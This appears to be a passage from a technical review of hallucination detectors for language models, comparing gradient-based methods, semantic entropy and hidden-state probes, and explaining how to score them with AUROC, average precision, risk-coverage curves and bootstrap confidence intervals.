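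Grünefeld and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four models. Their baseline averaged p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, where p is a token's probability, and had an AUROC of 0.60 on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, and the interval included zero. The gain on TruthfulQA might shrink with a better baseline, because p(1 − p) gives the same score to tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The test covered all answers, so the result could differ on confident ones.

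An answer's probability can be split among different spellings, so researchers who have sampled answers can add up the probabilities of those with the same meaning and match on the total.

The regression can also include the answer's length and the question-only score. The last term then measures what the detector adds beyond all the easily computed alternatives. A detector that still helps is measuring something other than confidence, length or the usual difficulty of the question. It may be reacting to how rare a fact is, so testing it on true but obscure facts would also be worthwhile.

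### Two shared test beds

Researchers can start from OpenHalDet, which provides common answers, labels and data splits for 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and leaves refusals out of the scoring. The table gives average AUROCs on OpenHalDet's eight question-answering datasets, not all of which test memory.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
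|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

SAPLMA and PRISM are both correctness probes, but PRISM adds a guiding prompt before it takes the hidden states. MIND also trains a classifier on hidden states, but without hand-labelled answers. Self-evaluation is a version of P(True).

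A trained detector does best on every model, though not always the same one, and it beats the best untrained score by 0.04 to 0.07. Because the untrained scores had no labelled data, this comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the hidden states.

Li and colleagues group detectors by the access they need, which hides the effect of training. Averaged over all tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, detectors with access to hidden states had an AUROC of 0.659, those that used probabilities 0.665 and those that used only text 0.661. The hidden-state average combines MIND, at 0.75, with CCS, which looks for a direction of truth without labels, at 0.57, so it doesn't show that hidden states are worthless.

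Identical conditions can still favour some detectors. OpenHalDet uses nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9, so semantic entropy gives the same score to every one-token answer with a probability of at least 0.9. This may partly explain why semantic entropy trails perplexity by 0.05 to 0.13, and it would matter even more in a test of confident errors.

The other test bed is LM-Polygraph, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) extend and evaluate in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. It covers eleven datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. Its 29 methods include perplexity, token entropy, P(True), several versions of semantic entropy and asking the model to state its confidence in words. Vashurin and colleagues rate the sampling methods as needing a lot of computation and most of those based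 on token probabilities as needing little. They say that the methods needing little computation often perform as well as those needing more.

Its detectors that use hidden representations model where the training examples lie in embedding space, without learning from answers labelled right or wrong. They flag inputs far from those examples, so they can miss errors on familiar subjects.

Neither test bed includes a gradient detector. OpenHalDet is the better starting point for adding one, because it already has trained probes for comparison and lets users add a detector without rebuilding the rest. Users would also have to draw new samples without the 0.9 limit, regroup the splits by entity and select the confident answers.

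## Scoring the detectors when errors are rare

A single AUROC over all answers can hide how a detector does on confident errors. Suppose 70% of a model's errors are uncertain and 30% are confident. A detector ranks an uncertain error above a random correct answer 95% of the time, but does no better than chance with a confident one. Its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

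0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815

Most readers would call that a good detector. A second detector with 0.90 on the uncertain errors and 0.60 on the confident ones would score 0.81 overall. The overall score therefore ranks the two detectors in the wrong order for anyone who cares about confident errors.

Researchers should therefore report the AUROC on the confident subset separately. Similarly, when Simhi and colleagues tested ways of reducing hallucinations, they separately scored errors that a model makes with certainty despite knowing the answer. They found that some methods with good average scores did disproportionately badly on these errors.

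The 0.50 in the sum comes from comparing confident errors with all correct answers, not just the confident ones. A paper should therefore state which comparison it reports.

### What an AUROC of 0.75 means in use

Suppose a model gives 10,000 confident answers, of which 300 (3%) are wrong and 9,700 are correct. Suppose also that the detector's scores are normally distributed in each group, with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that the two groups' average scores are 0.95 standard deviations apart. This distance is √2 times 0.674, the value below which 75% of a standard normal distribution lies.

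A cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the average score for correct answers flags 10% of them. This cut-off is 0.33 standard deviations above the average for errors, so it flags 37% of the errors. The detector catches 111 of the 300 errors but also flags 970 correct answers, so only about 10% of the flagged answers are wrong. Among the answers it doesn't flag, 2.1% are wrong, compared with 3% of all answers.

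A detector's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are wrong. The table gives the precision at three cut-offs. The last column gives what the detector's precision would be if half the answers were wrong.

| False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision at 3% errors | Precision at 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 97 | 21% | 89% |
| 10% | 111 | 970 | 10% | 79% |
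| 30% | 200 | 2,910 | 6% | 69% |

Many test sets are balanced, like the one Tan and colleagues made by pairing their confident errors with an equal number of correct answers. Balancing doesn't bias the AUROC or the share of errors caught, but it conceals how many false alarms a user would face for each real error. If the detector catches a share D of the errors at a false-alarm rate F, its precision at a base rate π is

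precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Anyone who tests on a balanced set can use this formula to report precision at the natural base rate. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flags anything is 97% accurate when 3% of the answers are wrong.

### Detection rate and precision-recall

Real scores rarely follow two normal distributions, so the AUROC doesn't determine how many errors a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most in this field. On TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.842 and semantic entropy 0.810, yet each caught 55% of the wrong answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. On long answers, where the task was to find invented names, dates and similar details, both had an AUROC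 of 0.71, but token entropy caught 30% and semantic entropy 39%.

A detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easy to interpret, and a false-alarm rate of 10% is reasonable for a small test. At 1%, the cut-off in a test with 900 correct answers would depend on the nine correct answers with the highest scores, which makes the result unstable.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of errors caught, at every cut-off. Average precision, also called AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), summarises the curve as the mean of the precision at each error's place in the ranking. If a detector ranks ten answers from most to least suspect and the errors come second and ninth, the precision is 1/2 at the first error and 2/9 at the second, so the average precision is 0.36. On a large test set, random scores give an average precision equal to the base rate.

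When errors are rare, average precision can show that a detector performs poorly even though its AUROC is high. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives a simulated example with a rare class in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that average precision isn't a better measure than AUROC just because one class is rare, although many researchers conclude that it is. Moving an error up one place, past a correct answer, raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises average precision more near the top. In the example with ten answers, moving the first error from second place to first raises average precision from 0.36 to 0.61, while moving the second error from ninth to eighth raises it only to 0.38. Either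 change raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.56. Average precision therefore suits a user who can check only the most suspect answers, however common errors are.

McDermott and colleagues also found that when pooled groups have very different base rates, average precision favours improvements in the group with more errors. They simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one version, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved overall average precision made the ranking worse within the 1% group. They didn't study hallucination detectors, but errors are much more common among uncertain answers than confident ones, so average precision over all answers could hide poor detection of confident errors even more than AUROC does.

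Average precision is also noisy. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, as in most confident subsets. Average precision on the confident subset is worth reporting as a second measure, along with the base rate.

### Risk and coverage

A system can also use a detector's score to decide whether to answer a question. It answers if the score is low and otherwise declines, which researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the score cut-off changes.

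Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarise the curve by its area, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A model that makes more errors has a larger area with any detector, so they subtract the area for a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any error, to get the excess area. A lower excess area is better.

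The system accepts the six invented answers from the earlier AUROC example one at a time, starting with the lowest score.

| Answers accepted | Latest answer | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | error, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | correct, 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | correct, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | error, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | error, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
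| Average | | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The excess area is 0.14, and all of it comes from the confident error at 0.2. If that error had come third instead of second, the excess area would be 0.06.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this sensitivity a flaw. An error counts towards the selective risk at every level of coverage from its own rank onwards, and it counts most when the system has accepted few answers. Among 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to the area as one ranked 500th. In a test on photographs, the system with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better area because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

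They propose dividing the accepted errors by all answers instead of only the accepted ones. An error in first place then counts about twice as much as one in 500th place. For a model with accuracy a, the new area is

(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

All detectors compared on the same set of answers have the same value of a, so the new measure ranks them exactly as AUROC does.

The older excess area does add something because it gives extra weight to confident errors, but it needs careful labelling. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) examined apparent hallucinations with low semantic entropy. Some were errors that the model repeated, such as answering that a third divided by a half is 6. In others, the main answer was wrong but the samples agreed on the right one, so entropy was low. The rest were labelling mistakes, so checking confident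 errors by hand matters even more with this measure.

A total over all answers can also hide how well a detector does on the confident ones. Geifman and colleagues followed an image classifier through training and computed the excess area separately for its 5,000 most confident and 5,000 least confident predictions. In the least confident half, the classifier's confidence ranked errors better as training continued. In the most confident half, the ranking improved and then got worse, and the finished classifier was among the worst versions.

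Tied scores also affect the curve. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have a semantic entropy of zero and 9 of those 60 are wrong. The system must accept all 60 or none, so its lowest possible risk may be 15%. Software that breaks ties by file order will draw points that no score threshold can produce. The curve should have one point for each distinct score.

### Target calibration error

A user may want to limit wrong answers to, for example, at most 10%. The researcher picks the highest cut-off that meets the limit on a calibration set, a group of labelled questions kept for this purpose, then measures the risk on the test set. Target calibration error is the average gap between the limit and the measured risk over a range of limits. If limits of 5%, 10% and 20% lead to test risks of 12%, 13% and 19%, the gaps are 7, 3 and 1 percentage points, and the error is 3.7 points, or 0.037.

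The measure ignores direction, so a system whose risk is below the target scores as badly as one whose risk is equally far above it. The measure also depends on the size of the calibration set. If the cut-off accepts 40 calibration answers and two are wrong, the observed risk is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 1% to 17%, so even a good detector can miss a strict target.

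### Semantic entropy against a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) applied all these measures to four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions rewritten without their answer options. An LLM judge labelled the main answers. For each model and question set, they used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

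Discrete semantic entropy was computed from ten samples at temperature 1. The correctness probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. A second logistic regression combined the two scores. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined | Excess area, entropy | Excess area, combined |
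|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.170 | 0.138 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.066 | 0.073 |

Entropy did better on Llama and Ministral, the probe did better on Qwen, and they tied on Gemma. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each contains information that the other lacks.

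Qwen's answers show why a probe might help with confident errors. Many of them, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these tied answers a wide range of scores, often higher for the wrong ones. But Phillips and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the tied answers alone, which would have been the most useful figure for judging detectors of confident errors. The probe also doesn't take the answer as input, so it may be detecting the kinds of question that Qwen gets wrong.

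The cluster at zero entropy can limit how far a system can reduce its risk. On BioASQ, entropy-based detectors couldn't bring Ministral's selective risk down to 15% unless it declined nearly every question. Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. Adding the probe lowered the floor and kept the measured risk closer to strict targets. The floor varies by model, since Llama got below 15% on TriviaQA with entropy alone while still answering a useful share of the questions.

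Adding the probe improved on the weaker entropy scores but less consistently on semantic entropy, although Phillips and colleagues conclude that it generally improves on entropy. Adding it to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers as perplexity does, raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Compared with semantic entropy, the combined score had a better AUROC in only 5 of the 12, a better excess area in 7 and a better target calibration error in 5. Averaged over the four models, its AUROC was higher on TriviaQA (0.84 against 0.83) but slightly lower on BioASQ (0.74 against 0.76) and MedicalQA (0.69 against 0.70).

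Changing a detector can also improve some measures and worsen others for the same model. For Qwen on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC and halved the excess area, but increased the target calibration error from 0.045 to 0.077.

The way Phillips and colleagues trained the combination may have lowered its scores. They fitted the second regression to the probe's scores on the probe's own training questions, where a probe does better than on new ones, and they mention a mild optimistic bias from this. The combination therefore probably gave the probe too much weight on the test questions, which would explain why it scored below entropy alone on Llama and Ministral. Training the second regression on questions not used to train the probe would fix this.

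MedicalQA was the clearest exception to the gains that Phillips and colleagues report. The models got only 17% to 23% of its questions right, and target calibration error is not very informative there. When a system declines every question, Phillips and colleagues score it as if it had answered them all. Gemma's calibration error is 0.657 with six of the seven detectors, which is close to its 83% error rate minus the average target of 17.5%, so the figure reflects the scoring rule more than the detectors.

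They also acknowledge that the results cover only short answers and small models, and that the probe needs labelled examples. With 150 test questions in each case, the AUROCs in the table have standard errors between 0.02 and 0.045.

### How precise is an AUROC?

A standard approximation by the statisticians Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. If A is the AUROC, m the number of errors and n the number of correct answers, then

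SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both score higher than the same correct answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one error scores higher than two random correct answers. For an AUROC of 0.70 measured on 100 errors and 900 correct answers, SE² is 82.7 / 90,000, so the standard error is 0.030. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±0.06.

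| Errors | Correct answers | 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 287 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 900 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | 1,800 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 900 | ±0.04 |
| 400 | 3,600 | ±0.03 |

The top row is the subset left by the twenty-sample filter in the earlier invented example. With 36 errors, a detector that scores 0.70 might have a true score of 0.60 or 0.80. Doubling the number of correct answers hardly changes this interval, because there are so few errors.

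Even with a large question set, detector scores are imprecise if there are very few correct or very few incorrect answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions with two 3-billion-parameter models. They labelled only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's as correct, and the 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. They report that the ranking of the detectors inverted between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but shuffling four detectors at random gives a correlation that low one time in six. The labels are also doubtful, because Llama-3.2-3B got 6% of the questions right here but 64% in the tests by Phillips and colleagues. The prompt or the labeller probably failed.

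### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors that score the same answers tend to do well or badly on the same samples of questions, because some errors are hard for both. Separate confidence intervals ignore this, so they can overlap even when one detector is reliably better. A paired bootstrap measures the difference directly:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original questions at random, with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
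2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

If two detectors' AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.03 and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is ±0.083. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to ±0.037. A lead of 0.05 would then be convincing, but it would look like noise if the analysis treated the errors as independent.

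Resampling errors and correct answers separately keeps the number of each fixed, which helps when errors are few. But resampling doesn't add new errors, and with only five or ten examples in one group, the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

Error bars should account for related questions, because their results are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons when questions are clustered in this way. A bootstrap can also account for the clusters by resampling whole groups of questions. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) resampled whole videos, with all their questions, 10,000 times. For short factual questions, each group would be the questions that share an entity.

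The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test questions. *PARALLAX* (2026), for example, resampled its test sets 1,000 times without retraining the probe, so its intervals don't include variation between training runs. It also shuffled the test labels 30 times to check that the AUROC fell to about 0.5. This check takes little compute and can reveal faults in the scoring code.

To measure the other sources of chance, researchers have to repeat the experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Each repeat draws new samples for semantic entropy, retrains the probe with a new split between training and validation questions, and draws new noise for EPGS. Perplexity on a saved answer involves no randomness, so it needs no repeats.

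Averaging over seeds reduces the noise in a model's outputs but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. If the questions contribute a standard error of 0.03 and the seeds a standard deviation of 0.02, one run has a total standard error of 0.036 and the average of five runs has 0.031. A paper that reports only the variation between its five seeds would give a standard error of 0.009, making the result look more than three times as precise as it is.

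## What the published comparisons found

Three 2026 studies compare a gradient detector with other kinds of detector, and their results conflict. Liew et al. and Kamat et al. report that gradients beat semantic entropy, while Grünefeld et al. found that a plain gradient norm performed close to chance on factual questions. The table gives each study's range of AUROCs across models on TriviaQA.

| Gradient detector | Models | Gradient detector's AUROC | Semantic entropy's AUROC |
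|---|---|---|---|
| EPGS, with BERTScore labels | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Grad Detect | 11 | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 4 | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

Only Liew and colleagues tested confident answers separately, so their study bears most directly on confident errors.

### EPGS on all answers

EPGS scores an answer by its gradient and by how much that gradient changes direction when noise is added to the question. Liew and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. They compared it with length-normalised entropy, two versions of semantic entropy, P(True), EigenScore and effective rank.

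EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and question set with BERTScore labels, but in only 6 with labels based on F1, which measures word overlap. The table leaves out the arithmetic problems and compares EPGS with the best of the other detectors in each case.

| Model and question set | EPGS, BERTScore labels | Best rival | EPGS, F1 labels | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
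| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
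| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On average, EPGS leads the best competing method by 0.05 with BERTScore labels and trails it by 0.01 with F1 labels. Its most solid result is on TriviaQA, where it leads on all three models with both types of label. On SQuAD, it trails on all three models with F1 labels.

Liew and colleagues criticise F1 for penalising correct answers that use different words from the reference. But BERTScore is no more reliable, since it agreed less well with an LLM judge than word overlap did in tests by Janiak and colleagues. Readers can't tell from either the F1 or the BERTScore labels which detector is better on SQuAD or Natural Questions.

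One baseline score also looks wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.484 for Llama-2 on SQuAD with BERTScore labels, which Liew and colleagues cite as the clearest failure of entropy. Yet discrete semantic entropy, which differs only in how it weights the groups of answers, had 0.665 in the same test. In the other eight factual tests with these labels, the two versions were within 0.011 of each other. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), they differ by at most 0.005 on five question sets. The 0.484 is therefore more likely to reflect a calculation error than a failure of entropy.

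Liew and colleagues also tested EPGS on three newer models, and it scored highest in six of nine tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, it led by 0.02 to 0.06 on every question set. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, EigenScore beat EPGS on TriviaQA (0.827 against 0.817), and length-normalised entropy beat it by 0.001 on Natural Questions. The Gemma-3-4B comparison left out three of the six baselines.

### EPGS on confident answers

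The confident subset contains questions on which five sampled answers largely agreed. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all six tests, but its lead varied greatly.

| Model and question set | EPGS | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.687, semantic entropy |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.622, length-normalised entropy |
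| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.675, P(True) |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.695, discrete semantic entropy |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.586 | 0.664, length-normalised entropy |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.761, discrete semantic entropy |

Liew and colleagues emphasise the lead of 0.14 over EigenScore for Llama-2 on SQuAD. Length-normalised entropy did better than EigenScore there, and the lead over it is 0.12, which is still large. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the lead over the best competing detector is between 0.005 and 0.027.

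The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of questions in each subset. In the earlier example with strongly correlated scores, the 95% interval for the difference between two detectors was about ±0.04. If the paper's subsets are similar in size to the one in that example, four of the six leads could be due to chance, while the two on SQuAD would exceed that margin.

SQuAD is a weak source for the main evidence, though. It is the question set on which F1 labels reversed the detectors' ranking across all answers, and Liew and colleagues used only BERTScore labels when they tested confident answers. They also describe SQuAD as a test of whether answers are grounded in supplied context. If their prompts included the Wikipedia paragraphs, many of the errors came from misreading the text rather than misremembering facts.

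On TriviaQA, EPGS's AUROC fell from 0.76 on all of Llama-2's answers to 0.70 on the confident ones, and from 0.81 to 0.72 for Llama-3. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, it held steady or rose. Surprisingly, so did the AUROC of some of the other detectors. Discrete semantic entropy, for example, rose from 0.69 on all of Llama-3's answers to Natural Questions to 0.76 on the confident ones. A small set of confident answers or a loose confidence filter could explain this, and either would make the comparison with EPGS less reliable.

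### Reversed scores on TruthfulQA

EigenScore and effective rank scored well below chance on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Liew and colleagues call this a "severe performance collapse", although an AUROC of 0.35 is as informative as one of 0.65, because flipping the sign of the score turns one into the other. The table shows the effect of flipping.

| Model | EPGS | EigenScore | EigenScore, flipped | Effective rank, flipped | P(True) |
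|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.670 | 0.386 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.699 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.689 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.658 | 0.353 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |

With the signs flipped, effective rank ties with EPGS on Mistral. EPGS still leads by 0.06 on Llama-2, and by only 0.01 over P(True) on Llama-3.

A plausible cause of the reversal is that popular misconceptions vary less than true answers. Grünefeld and colleagues give the example of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The popular false answer is always that they grow in your stomach, while true answers range from "nothing happens" to an account of digestion. A model that repeats the misconception has tightly clustered hidden states, and one that answers truthfully may have more scattered ones. The reversal is consistent across three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

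Someone without labelled answers still benefits from a detector whose scores shift in the same direction for errors on every question set, as those of EPGS did here. EPGS also led by 0.07 to 0.12 on HaluEval, the other specialised set that Liew and colleagues used.

### Whether the noise matters

Much of the EPGS score may come from the gradient before any noise is added, but Liew and colleagues don't report how well that gradient works alone. They did test replacing the noise with different prompts, a paraphrase of the question, or dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. The table averages their results over Llama-2 and Llama-3 on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions.

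| What replaced the noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard EPGS) | 0.751 |
| The prompt "You are a strict, factual encyclopedia." | 0.763 |
| The prompt "I just drank a coffee." | 0.757 |
| Dropout | 0.749 |
| An empty prompt | 0.745 |
| A paraphrase of the question | 0.703 |

Disturbing the input with a remark about coffee worked as well as adding random noise. Liew and colleagues take the matching results for noise and dropout as proof of their lemma that disturbing the input is equivalent to disturbing the weights. A simpler reading is that almost any disturbance works because most of the signal comes from the undisturbed gradient. Paraphrases scored lower, which counts somewhat against this reading because it shows that the kind of disturbance can matter.

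These averages are rough because some of the printed results look like copying errors. The prompt "Please answer this:" has the same six AUROCs as EPGS to four decimal places. The encyclopedia prompt and a prompt to think step by step share four of their six AUROCs.

Changing the amount of noise affected Llama-3 less than Llama-2, moving Llama-3's scores by at most 0.03. On both models and all three question sets, noise at a hundredth of the default did at least as well as the default. Liew and colleagues call the noise "tiny" in their conference summary, but the default noise is not tiny. The smaller noise is closer to their theory.

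Changing where the gradient comes from has a much larger effect. Across the three main models and three factual question sets, EPGS averaged an AUROC of 0.76 with gradients from the last block and 0.59 with gradients from the output matrix. This gap is the best sign in the paper that EPGS measures more than confidence, though it comes from all answers, not just the confident ones.

The results also depend on which words are scored. On Llama-2's SQuAD answers, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.77 when Llama-3, rather than the usual tagging model, picked out the entity. That 0.08 gain is far larger than EPGS's 0.01 lead over effective rank in the same test.

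Liew and colleagues also varied the temperature at which Llama-3 generated the main answer, and the AUROC on TriviaQA reached 0.85 at temperature 1. They conclude that the method works regardless of how the model's answer is selected. But at that temperature the model sometimes gives an answer to which it assigns low probability, and a gradient detector finds those errors easily.

### Grad Detect

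Grad Detect compares the gradients of a fixed reply, such as "Sure", with typical gradients for questions the model gets right or wrong. Kamat and colleagues tested it on eleven instruction-trained models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and SmolLM families. An LLM judge labelled the answers, and the researchers found that its labels agreed almost perfectly with their own reading of 500 answers. They then discarded answers at random until the categories were the same size. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

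| Detector | AUROC across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.52 to 0.57 |

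Grad Detect beat semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07 on every model, and the probe by 0.09 to 0.14. Some of the paper's summary statements don't match its results. Kamat and colleagues write that Grad Detect is 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy, but the gap in their results is 3 to 6 points. They also write that the probe beats all methods based on the output, but it scored below both softmax probability and semantic entropy on all eleven models.

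The last-layer probe poorly represents hidden-state detectors, so Grad Detect's lead over it can't show that gradients contain more information than activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes at every layer, and its results favor the middle ones.

Perplexity also does worse than softmax probability, which is surprising because both are calculated from the same token probabilities. The models could write up to 512 tokens, and in a long reply perplexity averages the few tokens that contain the answer with many that don't. The results may therefore differ for answers of one or two words.

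The last five layers reportedly hold over 97% of the useful gradient signal, but the first five do nearly as well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 75.0% with all layers, 74.2% with the last five and 72.8% with the first five. The last five therefore keep 97% of the improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, and the first five keep 91%. The signal is spread through the whole network, which is unsurprising because the gradient for an early layer passes back through all the later ones.

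Kamat and colleagues didn't test confident answers separately. In their closest experiment, they built the typical gradients only from high-confidence answers, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Keeping separate typical gradients for different levels of confidence raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Both figures are for all answers, so neither shows how well the method catches confident errors. The comparison also lacks a separate question-only baseline, which matters because the method never uses the model's answer.

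The Grad Detect paper mentions a development set for choosing the classifier's settings, but no separate test set for the final scores. Any resulting inflation of the scores would favour Grad Detect over semantic entropy, which needs no training.

Second, the results vary less than chance would predict. On all eleven models, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.3 or 0.4 points below accuracy on TriviaQA. Even if the evaluation used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gap should vary between models by much more than 0.1 points. Kamat and colleagues interpret the similar scores as a sign that the method works in any domain, but that wouldn't explain why the gap is nearly constant. The lead over semantic entropy is best treated as provisional until someone reproduces the results.

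### The gradient norm

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the simplest gradient score, the squared length of the gradient of the answer's average token probability. They used compressed versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-1B and Phi-4, and an LLM judge labelled the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. Output variance is p(1 − p), averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
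|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gradient norm and output variance | 0.61 | 0.63 |

By itself, the gradient norm was statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy and P(True) on TruthfulQA, and significantly worse than both on TriviaQA. The combined detector had the best average on TruthfulQA, but most of its performance came from output variance, which can be computed without gradients.

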